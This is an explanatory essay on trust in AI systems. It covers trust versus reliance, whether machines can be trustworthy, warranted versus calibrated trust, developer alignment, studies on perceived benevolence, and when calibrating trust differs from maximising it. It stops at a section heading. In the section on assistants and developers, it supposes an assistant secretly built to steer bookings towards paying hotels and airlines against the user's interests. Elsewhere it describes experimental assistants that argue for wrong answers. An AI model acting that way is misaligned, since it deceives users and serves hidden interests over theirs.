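# Trust in AI systems: transparency, calibration and the difference between warranted trust and more trust

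## What does it mean to trust an AI system, and when is that trust warranted?

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does, based on the belief that it will do what the person expects. A doctor who lets a diagnostic program settle a doubtful case trusts in this sense, and so does someone who gives a chatbot their bank details to book a holiday. Psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and regulators ask what leads people to trust such systems and whether they are right to.

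*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) traces the question of when to trust a machine to the 1980s, when researchers found that people followed computerised decision aids even when the advice was clearly wrong. In other cases, operators trusted their control systems too little, and accidents followed. This work led to the idea of calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the machine can do. Researchers never agreed on terms, though. Of the 65 studies in the review, sixteen dealt with "calibrated trust", eight with "appropriate reliance" and six with "warranted trust", and different authors gave the same term different meanings.

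### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A system's trustworthiness is its actual ability and disposition to do what people trust it to do, whether or not anyone believes in it. Trust belongs to the person, who usually cannot inspect trustworthiness directly and has to infer it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, therefore separate actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which is the impression a person forms. People form these impressions quickly and from little evidence, as they do with strangers, and irrelevant features can sway their judgment. An engineer can program a system to be safe and accurate, but this does not guarantee that people will trust it.

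Relying on a system means acting on its output, as a driver acts on the assumption that the seat belt will hold. In the standard account, a person perceives a system as trustworthy, comes to trust it, and then relies on it. Everett and colleagues report exceptions in both directions. Some people say they trust a system but never use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes look high. Others use systems they say they distrust. In one cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their own judgements about equally after advice from either. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence that the public trusts a product, and trust surveys only weakly predict who will use it.

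### What people judge when they decide whether to trust

Most psychological research on trust in AI borrows a model from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that they will do something important to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they don't take the risk of bringing any.

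In their model, three perceptions of the other party contribute to trust. Ability is the skill to have influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is sticking to principles that person finds acceptable.

Mayer and colleagues illustrate the model with an employee looking for a mentor. Suppose a senior manager is skilled and honest but has no attachment to the employee. If the employee confesses a mistake, the manager may use that information in whatever way most helps the company. A well-meaning mentor without ability is no safer, because a mentor who doesn't know what to tell whom in the firm can accidentally damage the employee's career. A lack of any one quality can undermine trust, but Mayer and colleagues treat each quality as a matter of degree and don't specify how low one can fall before trust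 fails.

Everett and colleagues reduce trust in AI to two kinds. Performance trust is trust that a system is capable and reliable, and moral trust is trust that it is ethical and sincere. A person can have moral trust in a system that isn't a moral agent, so long as they judge it as if it were one. The two kinds vary independently, since a system can be highly capable but deceptive, or well-meaning in design but unreliable. How much each matters also depends on the product. In a study they cite of twenty AI systems, performance was the better indicator of overall trust in Google Maps, while morality was the better indicator for autonomous killer drones.

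A closely related pair of terms, competence trust and alignment trust, describes a user's trust in a product. Competence trust is the belief that a system or its developer can do the task, and it is nearly the same as performance trust. Alignment trust is the belief that a system or its developer acts in line with the user's interests and values. It overlaps with moral trust but differs from it because what serves the user may harm someone else. Everett and colleagues mention a finding that people trust self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians. Whether a belief in good intentions also makes people use a system more is a separate empirical question.

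### Can people trust a machine at all?

Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust covers only parties that the trusting person sees as acting with a will of their own. Some philosophers go further and hold that trust makes sense only between persons. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In a 2019 newspaper article, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Expert commentary*, he called the document's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

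*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) lays out the reasoning behind this charge. On this argument, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill, or honours moral obligations towards whoever trusts it. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. They cannot be untrustworthy either, because applying either term to them is a category mistake.

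The distinction between trust and reliance comes from decades of work on trust between people. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces it to Annette Baier's observation that people who trust can be betrayed, while people who merely rely on something, such as a stool, can only be disappointed. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests AI against three accounts of trust and also concludes that AI can be relied on but not trusted. AI fails the affective account because it has no emotional states, and the normative account because it cannot bear responsibility for its actions. It satisfies the rational account, which treats trust as a calculation about what the other party will do, but Ryan regards that as mere reliance. Freiman also worries that if people call machines trustworthy, they may start to hold machines responsible and overlook the humans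 who should answer for the damage.

One reply is that someone who trusts an AI system may really be trusting its developers and testers, just as someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is really trusting the people who built and maintain it. This keeps responsibility with people, as Freiman wants. But the account is incomplete, because a well-intentioned developer can release a system that behaves in unintended ways. In that case, whether to trust the developer and whether to trust the system are questions with different answers.

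Another reply starts from how people behave. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a sensible remark but balked at the same remark about the moon or a number. People also form emotional bonds with chatbots that they know to be machines. The attitude therefore exists, and it has effects. Someone who treats a chatbot as a trusted friend, for example, may tell it what they would tell a friend. This doesn't refute Metzinger, since millions of people can share a confusion, and Everett and colleagues grant that talk of trust in AI may be, strictly speaking, a conceptual mistake.

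Two further replies challenge the premise about goodwill. *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 response to commentators, points out that people ordinarily think they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's wreck. Any theory that makes betrayal essential to trust must explain why nearly everyone is wrong about this. *Beyond the algorithm* summarises the other reply, in which the philosophers Simion and Kelp replace goodwill with a disposition to fulfil one's obligations as the basis of trustworthiness. They argue that a machine acquires obligations from its functions, both those its designers intended and those it has built up through a history of successful performance. A diagnostic tool that misses tumours would then be failing to meet an obligation, even though it has no ill will.

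Zanotti and colleagues prefer to keep two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI, with a common core. In both, one party is vulnerable under uncertainty, and reliability is necessary but not enough. Trust between people typically also requires something like goodwill or moral obligation, while trust in AI also requires properties such as fairness, respect for the user's autonomy, and openness about how the system works. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. Such programs have matched or beaten doctors in tests, but some have performed significantly worse on dark skin.

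The objection is sound against anyone who credits a chatbot with goodwill. It does not apply to a thinner notion of trust, accepted vulnerability plus an expectation, because that does not require the machine to have an inner life. Metzinger also argues that an untrustworthy company with good, robust AI will behave unethically to greater effect, and none of these replies refutes that point. It is a reason to ask about the developer as well as the system.

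### When trust is warranted

A person can trust a good system for a bad reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the best account of this possibility, in four steps.

Trust requires risk, so the person must see some outcome as both undesirable and possible. For example, a loan officer who uses a credit-scoring program runs the risk that an applicant with a good score will default. Jacovi and colleagues dismiss experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, because nothing is at stake.

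"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" argues that all trust in AI is trust that a contract will hold, where a contract is an explicit or implicit expectation about a particular behaviour in a particular context. A user may trust a program to be accurate but not to keep data private. Another example comes from the researcher Robert Hoffman, who trusts a word processor with simple documents but is equally sure it will crash on long ones full of images. A question about whether someone trusts an AI system therefore needs to specify the behaviour and the context.

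A user can trust the pattern of a model's right and wrong answers even when its overall accuracy is no better than chance. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than a coin. To illustrate with invented numbers, such a model might be right about 90 in 100 salaried applicants and 10 in 100 self-employed ones, with the two groups equally large. A user who knows only the overall accuracy has no reason to rely on the model, but one who knows the pattern can follow its answers for salaried applicants, reverse them for self-employed ones, and be right 90 times in 100.

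An AI system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person trusts the system with respect to the contract if they perceive it as capable of keeping the contract and accept being vulnerable to its actions.

Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted. Distrust is likewise warranted when the system's incapacity causes it.

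Jacovi and colleagues use the example of a polished interface to explain why the cause of trust matters. Well-funded projects tend to produce both polished interfaces and accurate models, but the interface does not improve the model's predictions. If a user trusts a model because of its interface, that trust would remain even if the model became much less accurate. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. They cite a medical case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

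### Where warranted trust comes from

A system's trustworthiness can lead a user to trust it in two ways. One is intrinsic trust, which comes from the system's reasoning. The user must understand how the system actually arrives at its answers, and that process must match the user's prior idea of good reasoning. A patient places this kind of trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies. A small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow, but a layperson who doesn't know what sound reasoning in the field looks like gains no intrinsic trust from following it.

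Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. The user is trusting a method of evaluation, which may be an expert's opinion, the system's record in use, or its score on a set of test cases. For this trust to be warranted, the system must be trustworthy, and the evaluation must be one that an untrustworthy system could not pass. Accuracy on one hospital's patients may be weak evidence of accuracy on another's. A test of overall accuracy also does not show whether a program treats two groups of people equally, which is a different contract and needs a different test.

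This scheme does not cover trust in a developer. Jacovi and colleagues class that as trust between people, and they think their causal definition does not apply to it.

### Testing for warrant

Asking users how much they trust a system cannot show whether that trust is warranted, because warranted and unwarranted trust feel the same to the user. Even data scientists developed unwarranted trust in an experiment by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Jacovi and colleagues. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring users' trust, changing how trustworthy the system actually is, and then measuring trust again. The amount that trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

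In a hypothetical experiment, volunteers act as loan officers, using a program that is right about 90 applicants in every 100. They depend on the program because they have too little time to read the files themselves, and they have something to lose because each bad loan reduces their fee. At first they expect, on average, 88 of the next 100 scores to be right. The researchers then switch to a version that is right 60 times in 100, without changing what appears on the screen, and let the volunteers see over many rounds which loans go bad.

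If accuracy drops by 30 points and the average expectation falls by 25, from 88 to 63, most of the trust was warranted. If the expectation falls only to 85, nearly all the trust came from something other than accuracy, perhaps the look of the screens. A comparison group that keeps the original program makes either result more reliable. If that group's expectation drifts down by 2 points anyway, the worse program accounts for 23 points of the drop in the first case and 1 in the second.

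In practice, the test can give the wrong result if it is too short. An officer might trust the program because a strict regulator approved it. That trust may well be warranted, since a bad program would have failed the approval. But if researchers degrade the program on Monday and question the officer again on Tuesday, the officer's trust will not have changed, because the regulator has not had time to review the program again. A short experiment would record this as unwarranted trust. Any such test has to run long enough for people to learn of the change through whatever source their trust is based on. Jacovi and colleagues themselves describe the methods in this area as underdeveloped.

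### Trust that is right by luck

Calibrated trust is trust whose level matches how trustworthy the system is for the task. It is better kept separate from warranted trust, which depends on what causes the trust, although Jacovi and colleagues mention "calibrated" as another name for warranted trust and much of the literature treats the two as one. Mehrotra and colleagues make the same distinction. They expect warranted trust to be mostly appropriate, but allow that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The four combinations look like this for loan officers, again with invented numbers.

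| | Calibrated: the level matches | Not calibrated: the level is off |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted: trust depends on how good the program is | The officer has followed up old scores and expects 90 in 100 to be right. The program gets 90 right. | The officer has followed up old scores but remembers the errors best, and expects 70. The program gets 90 right. |
| Unwarranted: trust depends on something else | The officer likes the clean screens and expects 90 to be right. The program happens to get 90 right. | The officer likes the clean screens and expects 90 to be right. The program gets 60 right. |

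The two officers in the left-hand column would give the same answer in a survey today, since both expect 90, and both are correct. But if an updated version gets only 70 right, the officer who follows up scores will notice and adjust, while the one who admires clean screens will go on expecting 90. Software changes far more often than bridges do, so an expectation that is correct by luck has less time to stay correct. The officer in the top right-hand cell is wrong today but is looking at relevant evidence, and a fuller record of past scores could correct the error.

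*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* discusses similar cases among patients. One patient trusts an excellent physician merely because the physician is a remote friend of the patient's sister-in-law. Another trusts a sound medical AI because it is convenient to use. Both get good treatment, but the paper argues that someone who trusts without checking for trustworthiness is likely to trust a charlatan or a dangerous program in the same way, and that the first good outcome hides this danger. A match between trust and reliability at one moment therefore does not show that the match will last. The argument is persuasive as general policy, though it gives the lucky patient no reason to regret the outcome.

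### The assistant and its developer

Jacovi and colleagues leave the developer out, and for commercial products that is a large omission. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, put the developer back in. The paper comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, themselves employed by a developer, and it concerns assistants that plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its account crosses two objects of trust, the assistant and the developer, with two things a user may expect of each, competence and alignment. An assistant is trustworthy if it meets the first two of these conditions, and for that to be possible its developer must meet the other two:

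- The assistant has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do.
- The assistant is aligned with the user's values and interests.
- The developer has the competence to build an assistant with those capabilities.
- The developer has the competence, motives and commitments to build an assistant that is aligned with the user's values and interests.

Alignment here covers both benevolence and integrity as Mayer and colleagues use the terms. The fit is imperfect because they defined benevolence as goodwill apart from a profit motive, and companies generally build assistants to make money. The fourth condition therefore requires only that the developer's motives and commitments lead it to serve the user even when other incentives conflict with doing so.

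Each condition can fail separately. Inflated marketing or fluent output can persuade people that an assistant is more capable than it is. If a developer trains a medical assistant on posts from an amateur forum, it may give convincing but unsafe advice, which the developer did not intend. In other cases, the developer's aims are the problem. A user may believe that an assistant books holidays to suit the user's tastes, as a trusted friend would, when its developer designed it to favour hotels and airlines that have paid for access. That trust is misplaced even if the assistant and its developer are both competent, and the user will not discover this by testing only whether the bookings go through.

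Manzini and colleagues distinguish two senses in which trust can be justified. Trust can be justified by the evidence, when the user has good reason to believe the system is trustworthy, or by the facts, when the system really is trustworthy. They hold that the facts ultimately matter, but that users can act only on the evidence they have. In their view, good evidence makes it reasonable for a user to trust a system but does not make it unreasonable to decline.

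Trust can be reasonable given a user's evidence even if the system is not trustworthy. For example, a user who reads a careful but entirely forged safety report reasonably trusts a bad system. A patient who picks a sound medical AI for its convenience trusts a good system, but without evidence that it is sound. Reasonable trust also differs from warranted trust, which must depend on what the system is actually like. If the forged report would have looked identical whatever the system was like, the trust it produces fits the evidence but is unwarranted.

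Developers know how an assistant works, what it optimises for and which safety checks they have run, but users mostly do not. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from three levels: the design of the assistant, the practices of the company, and outside bodies with powers of oversight. They add that even good documentation can signal trustworthiness but not prove it, because assistants act independently enough that some uncertainty always remains.

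## Do people use an AI system more confidently when they believe it acts in their interests?

Someone who thinks a health chatbot wants them to get well will presumably tell it more, question it less and come back sooner than someone who suspects it of selling supplements. This expectation combines three claims: believing in a system's good intentions raises the trust people report, makes them use the system or follow its advice more, and leaves them better off. Any one of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

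### One chatbot, three sets of motives

The best evidence on reported trust comes from an experiment that changed only what people heard about the system. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) recruited 310 people to try a mental health support chatbot. Each person talked to it for about half an hour to decide whether to recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told some participants that the chatbot had no motives, some that it cared about their well-being, and the rest that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them.

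About half the participants in each group talked to an agent built on GPT-3, a language model that writes fluent text, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. Within each half, everyone had the same agent, regardless of what they had heard about it.

Afterwards participants rated statements about the agent from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings from the 160 people who talked to the GPT-3 agent:

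| Statement | Told it was manipulative | Told it had no motives | Told it was caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy | 3.81 | 4.59 | 5.13 |
| The agent is empathetic | 3.88 | 4.15 | 5.24 |
| I would recommend it to a friend | 3.83 | 3.89 | 4.83 |
| It gave effective mental health advice | 3.58 | 3.65 | 4.52 |
| I want to talk to it again | 3.48 | 3.63 | 4.52 |

The averages and standard deviations that Pataranutaporn and colleagues report imply a gap in trustworthiness ratings of about 0.8 standard deviations between the caring and manipulative groups, which is large by the usual conventions. The gap between the caring group and the group told of no motives is about 0.3, and with some fifty people in each group, a gap that small could be due to chance. So the warning accounts for at least as much of the trust result as the reassurance does. But on the other four statements,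 the warning barely changed the ratings, while the reassurance raised them by about a point.

People were also more likely to believe a favourable description of the agent. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that the agent was caring believed it, against 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The few who concluded that the GPT-3 agent was manipulative rated its trustworthiness at 2.38, while those who concluded that it was caring rated it at 5.17. That gap is twice as wide as the one in the table, but it is weaker evidence because these groups are based on what people concluded, and a bad conversation may have led some of them to decide that the agent meant harm.

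### Why the extra trust is unwarranted

Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for warranted trust, meaning trust caused by a system's trustworthiness, by changing the system but not its appearance. This experiment instead kept the system the same and changed its description. If trust had depended only on the agent's real qualities, the three groups would have rated it about the same. Their ratings differed by up to 1.3 points, and since the agent was identical for all three, that part of the trust was unwarranted. The distrust in the group given the manipulative description was also unwarranted, because the agent was no more malicious for them than for the others.

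When people thought the GPT-3 agent was manipulative, their messages grew more negative as the session went on, and so did its replies. When people thought it was caring, its replies became slightly more positive on one of the two measures of sentiment, but their own messages did not. Some participants may therefore have been rating a real difference in how the agent had treated them. But they had produced that difference themselves by acting on what they believed, so it is not evidence of how the agent is disposed towards users in general.

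The participants' trust was reasonable, since a researcher's statement that a program is caring is some evidence that it is. But their trust was still unwarranted, because they would have read the same sentence whatever the agent was like. A developer's statement about its product could be better grounds for trust, but only if something, such as a penalty for lying, made the statement depend on the truth.

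The 150 people in the experiment who used ELIZA rated its trustworthiness at about 1.9, and the motive they were told it had made no detectable difference. Even a description of ELIZA as caring did not make up for its repetitive and often nonsensical replies. Averaged over the three descriptions, the trust rating was 2.6 points higher for GPT-3 than for ELIZA, about double the largest difference between descriptions. People were responding to the system as well as to its description, though a fluent program isn't necessarily safe to confide in.

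A vague hint of goodwill may have no effect. In a study reported in *Understanding affective trust in AI*, participants read about ten AI applications, which were described to some as "augmented intelligence" that "collaborates with" people and to others simply as "artificial intelligence". The friendlier wording changed neither how benevolent the applications seemed nor how much affective (emotional) trust people felt towards them.

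### Good intentions count for less than competence

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled the findings of 65 articles. Reliability predicted trust, and so did anthropomorphism, meaning how human a system seems. Some of the predictors had no bearing on how well the AI performed. The abstract recommends the findings to designers who want to "elicit higher or lower levels of trust, as they require". Such findings do allow this, which is a fair reason to worry about them. Everett and colleagues note from the same analysis that performance predicted trust less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for plain algorithms and self-driving vehicles, so perceived character could matter more in the products that people talk to.

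In a larger analysis, Yu (2025) combined 120 studies from 104 articles in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*. Trust correlated at .70 with the system's perceived ability, .27 with its perceived benevolence and .20 with its perceived integrity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in trust associated with each, which is about half for ability, 7% for benevolence and 4% for integrity.

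The real gap is probably narrower than this. As Everett and colleagues point out, many trust questionnaires include items such as "The system is reliable", so part of the link between ability and trust comes from asking about ability twice. Yu's search also ended in April 2023, before most research on generative chatbots appeared.

More recent work on chatbots also ranks benevolence low. In Lalot and Bertram's *When the bot walks the talk* (2024), whose main study had 1,001 participants, perceived ability and integrity were the predictors of trust. Kern (2025), summarising the result for the University of Basel in *Conversing with chatbots*, writes that benevolence matters less as long as the other two are present. Yu's figures put benevolence slightly ahead of integrity, but the margins of error overlap, so their order is unsettled. This may not matter much here, since alignment trust covers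 both.

These studies ask people what they think of a system, but Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, changed the system itself. They instructed a chatbot to show low, medium or high warmth (friendliness) and low, medium or high competence, in every combination. Each of the 58 people in this part of the experiment had 18 exchanges with it on a topic such as biology or relationship advice. Raising competence from low to high increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. Raising warmth from low to high increased it by 0.6 points, nearly all of it between low and medium.

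Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth reduced frustration by 0.7 points on average and competence reduced it by 2.2, with no sign that either effect depended on the other. These results do not support the remark in their discussion that friendliness without competence increased frustration. A friendly but incompetent chatbot was frustrating because it was incompetent, and its friendliness helped a little. Another 57 participants used chatbots that varied in empathy. When the chatbot showed that it understood what the user was thinking, trust rose by half a point. When it seemed to share the user's feelings, people felt closer to it but did not trust it more. Warmth and empathy are matters of manner, however, and a chatbot can be charming while serving the interests of whoever pays for it. Users may know this.

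People can misjudge how competent a system is. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh about their overall trust in ChatGPT and their trust in it for eleven tasks. Trust in ChatGPT to supply references correlated most strongly with overall trust (.31), although ChatGPT was known to invent references. Bouyzourn and Birch suggest that students mistake confident answers for accurate ones.

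The students trusted ChatGPT less with references than with anything else, rating it 2.19 out of 5. One student interviewed had looked up the references it gave and found that they did not exist. The correlation shows only that the minority who did trust the references tended to trust ChatGPT overall, perhaps because their general confidence extended to a task where it was misplaced. The students' broader impressions of ChatGPT's expertise (.55) and its handling of ethical risk (.44) predicted overall trust better than any single task did. The ethical risk measure was the closest the survey had to a measure of good intentions. Seeming human had no significant link with trust, and one student said that ChatGPT's attempts to be human-like made her feel she was being tricked.

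### From trusting to using

The link is weaker when the outcome is what people do. In Yu's analysis, trust as an attitude correlated at .40 with the intention to rely on a system and at .26 with behaviour that showed trust, and both figures varied widely between studies. If perceived benevolence affects behaviour only by raising trust, its correlation with behaviour should be roughly .07 (.27 times .26), which would be hard to detect in an experiment of ordinary size. The true figure could be higher if perceived benevolence also affects behaviour in some other way, for instance by making a system pleasant to use.

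Attitudes and behaviour sometimes show opposite patterns. In the studies that Yu pooled, older people reported slightly less trust in AI than younger people but behaved as if they trusted it slightly more, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment on stated motives has the same weakness. People who were told that the GPT-3 agent was caring said they were more eager to talk to it again, but their conversations were no longer than other participants'. This is poor evidence either way, because every session lasted about half an hour and nobody could return the next day. The experiment did not check whether people followed the agent's advice.

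*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) offers an explanation for why people rely on sources they trust less, based on interviews with students who compared answers from AI with answers from human experts. The students trusted the experts more but relied on the AI more. Their trust depended on how good they thought the source's knowledge was, while their reliance depended on social factors that favored the AI. For example, a student may think the lecturer knows better but still ask the chatbot because asking the lecturer is awkward. If this explanation is right, convincing students that a chatbot means well would change what they say about it but not how much they use it.

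People can also become more willing to use a system without trusting it more. Lalot and Bertram showed participants sample conversations with an invented chatbot called Conversea. In one version, it addressed users by name and referred back to earlier chats. People judged this version more benevolent and more able, and they said they would be more willing to use it, but they did not trust it more. They were more willing to use it because it seemed more human. The participants only imagined using Conversea, so this too is evidence about intentions.

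A direct test would vary what a system is trying to do and record whether people go along with it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and gave a final answer to each. On the early questions, some assistants always argued for the right answer, while others always argued for the wrong one and so were in effect working against the user. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to tell the two apart, and helpful assistants persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for unhelpful ones. Without feedback, unhelpful assistants still persuaded participants 48% of the time, and helpful ones did so no more often.

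Jones and colleagues told participants nothing about motives, so the experiments don't measure the effect of believing that an assistant means well. They do suggest why that effect might be small. Reliance on the assistants tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. If most people already give a chatbot the benefit of the doubt, as they did even when told that the mental health agent was manipulative, assuring them that it means well would add little.

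In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then built three AI advisers for each person. The advisers addressed dilemmas such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. Participants chose to ask the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases, so they were not simply looking for agreement.

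Park and colleagues then asked which adviser, if any, participants would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of cases when the task was to give advice, and in 38% when the AI would act on their behalf. Sharing a user's values evidently does not guarantee that the user will let an AI act for them. The study cannot show how much shared values help, because every adviser shared at least one of the participant's preferred option and reasons, which left no baseline for comparison. The tasks were also hypothetical, and people may be bolder or more cautious when a real assistant offers to clear their inbox.

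### Whether the user is better off

Whether confident use helps or harms people depends on whether the system deserves their confidence. Yu found a correlation of -.38 between trust in an AI system and performance on the task, so people who trusted it more did worse. The figure comes from only two articles. In one, participants planned nutritious meals with an AI's help, and those who trusted it more followed more of its wrong suggestions. In the other, participants classified items, and those with more trust made more mistakes. A system that was always right would presumably have produced the opposite result, so the figure describes what happens when advice is fallible, as most advice is.

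The best case that this belief helps people comes from mental health. MIT News reports that the team that ran the motives experiment sees a possible use for its finding in treatment, where believing that an AI is empathetic could help a patient. Participants who were told that the GPT-3 agent was caring rated its advice as more effective. But these ratings were opinions given after one session, and nobody measured whether participants felt better a month later. The team also warns that describing an agent as caring could make it seem more capable than it is and lead people to follow bad advice. One of the researchers, Pattie Maes, suggests priming people to be more careful.

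People's interests conflict, so a system that acts in one person's interests may act against another's. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that an unfair decision by an AI seems less unjust to people who gain from it. In a die-rolling task, participants were more likely to cheat when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. A user may therefore be right that a system acts in their interests, and use it more confidently for that reason, even when this harms someone else.

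Of the three claims, only the one about stated trust holds, but perceived competence matters more, and describing a program as kind does not make people trust it if it talks nonsense. The claim about use is plausible but unproven, because the evidence is mostly what people say they would do. The claim about benefit is false as a general rule, because whether users gain depends on whether the system's intentions are as good as they believe. In the experiment that raised trust most clearly, the researchers had made those intentions up.

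## When does calibrating trust differ from maximising it?

Long before chatbots existed, researchers who studied autopilots and factory controls had reasons to reject the goal of maximising trust, even in useful systems. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite mistakes that operators make with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering how this will affect operators' performance. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse by operators.

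Lee and See argue in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, that people rely on automation too much or too little partly because their trust does not match what it can do. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, however, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. More trust might have helped at the mills but would have made things worse on the ship. Lee and See therefore advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

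"Trust in Automation" (Lee and See, 2004) describes two ways besides calibration that trust can match or fail to match a system. Resolution is how strongly trust responds to differences in capability, and it is poor if a large drop in capability lowers trust only slightly. Specificity concerns whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. Trust can be at the right level on average and still lead to bad decisions if it lacks specificity.

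### A worked example

Suppose a user has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, 60 of them routine and 40 hard, and can consult an AI. The AI is right on 95% of the routine questions and 50% of the hard ones. Without the AI, the user is right on 70% of each kind. These numbers are invented.

| What the user does | Right on routine questions (of 60) | Right on hard questions (of 40) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
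| Never relies on the AI | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Always relies on the AI | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| Relies on it only for routine questions | 57 | 28 | 85 |

Maximising trust would give the user 77 right answers instead of 70, so a developer could truthfully report that users who trusted the product more got more answers right. But the user would do better still by trusting the AI on the routine questions and ignoring it on the hard ones.

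Now suppose the AI is right 95% of the time on everything. Always relying on it gives 95 right answers, while relying on it only for routine questions still gives 85. A user with calibrated trust would rely on the AI for every question, and a developer trying to maximise trust would recommend the same. The two goals can also agree when the AI is less accurate. If nobody can check its answers, it only has to beat the user's 70% on every kind of question the user can tell apart.

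An uneven AI can be more useful than a more accurate one. Imagine a second AI that is right on 80% of both routine and hard questions, with no pattern to its errors that the user can spot. The user does best by always following it, which gives 80 right answers out of 100. With the original AI, the user gets 85, even though that AI is only 77% accurate. Lee and See raise this possibility when they suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes be preferable because people can understand it. They do not say how often this happens.

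A well-calibrated confidence score may not help the user either. If the original AI gave every answer a confidence score of 77%, the score would be calibrated, since 77 of the 100 answers are right, but the user could not tell from it which answers to accept. If it gave 80% for routine questions and 30% for hard ones, both figures would be wrong, yet a user who had learned what cutoff to use could make all the right choices. In *U-Trustworthy Models*, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) prove more generally that when decisions depend on whether a model's score passes a threshold, calibrated scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for the best results, whereas ranking the cases correctly is sufficient.

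### When a check is worth its cost

The user in this example could only accept an answer or work alone, but in practice people can often check the answer. Suppose that a check takes effort c and always catches an error, which the user can then fix, and that an uncaught error does harm L, measured on the same scale. If the AI is right with probability p, relying on it unchecked does harm (1 − p)L on average, while checking takes effort c every time. Relying unchecked is therefore best only when (1 − p)L is less than c.

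Suppose a traveller uses an AI that is right 90% of the time about both restaurant opening hours and train times, and the traveller can check either in two minutes. A wrong opening time wastes 10 minutes, so relying on the AI unchecked loses one minute on average, less than a check would take. A wrong train time wastes 60 minutes, so the average loss is six minutes and the traveller should check. Checking saves time on average only when a wrong answer would waste more than 20 minutes.

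The traveller's trust is the same in both cases, and it is calibrated, because the traveller expects 90% of the answers to be right and 90% are. Only the stakes differ, so calibrated trust does not by itself tell people how much to rely on a system. They also need to know how bad an error would be. Relying on the AI for the trains without checking would make sense only if it were right more than 96.7% of the time (1 − 2/60). If an error lost the traveller 600 minutes, the figure would be 99.7%.

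Most checks miss some errors. If a check catches a share d of them, it is worthwhile when d(1 − p)L is greater than c. For the train times, a two-minute check is worthwhile if it catches more than a third of the errors.

This reasoning can also explain some behaviour that looks careless. Lee and See report that people with several other tasks often missed the failures of highly reliable automation, while people whose only task was to monitor it caught almost all of them. The busy operators may have trusted the automation too much, or they may have sensibly weighed the chance of a failure against the attention that monitoring would take from their other tasks. A missed failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

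### What pulls the two goals apart

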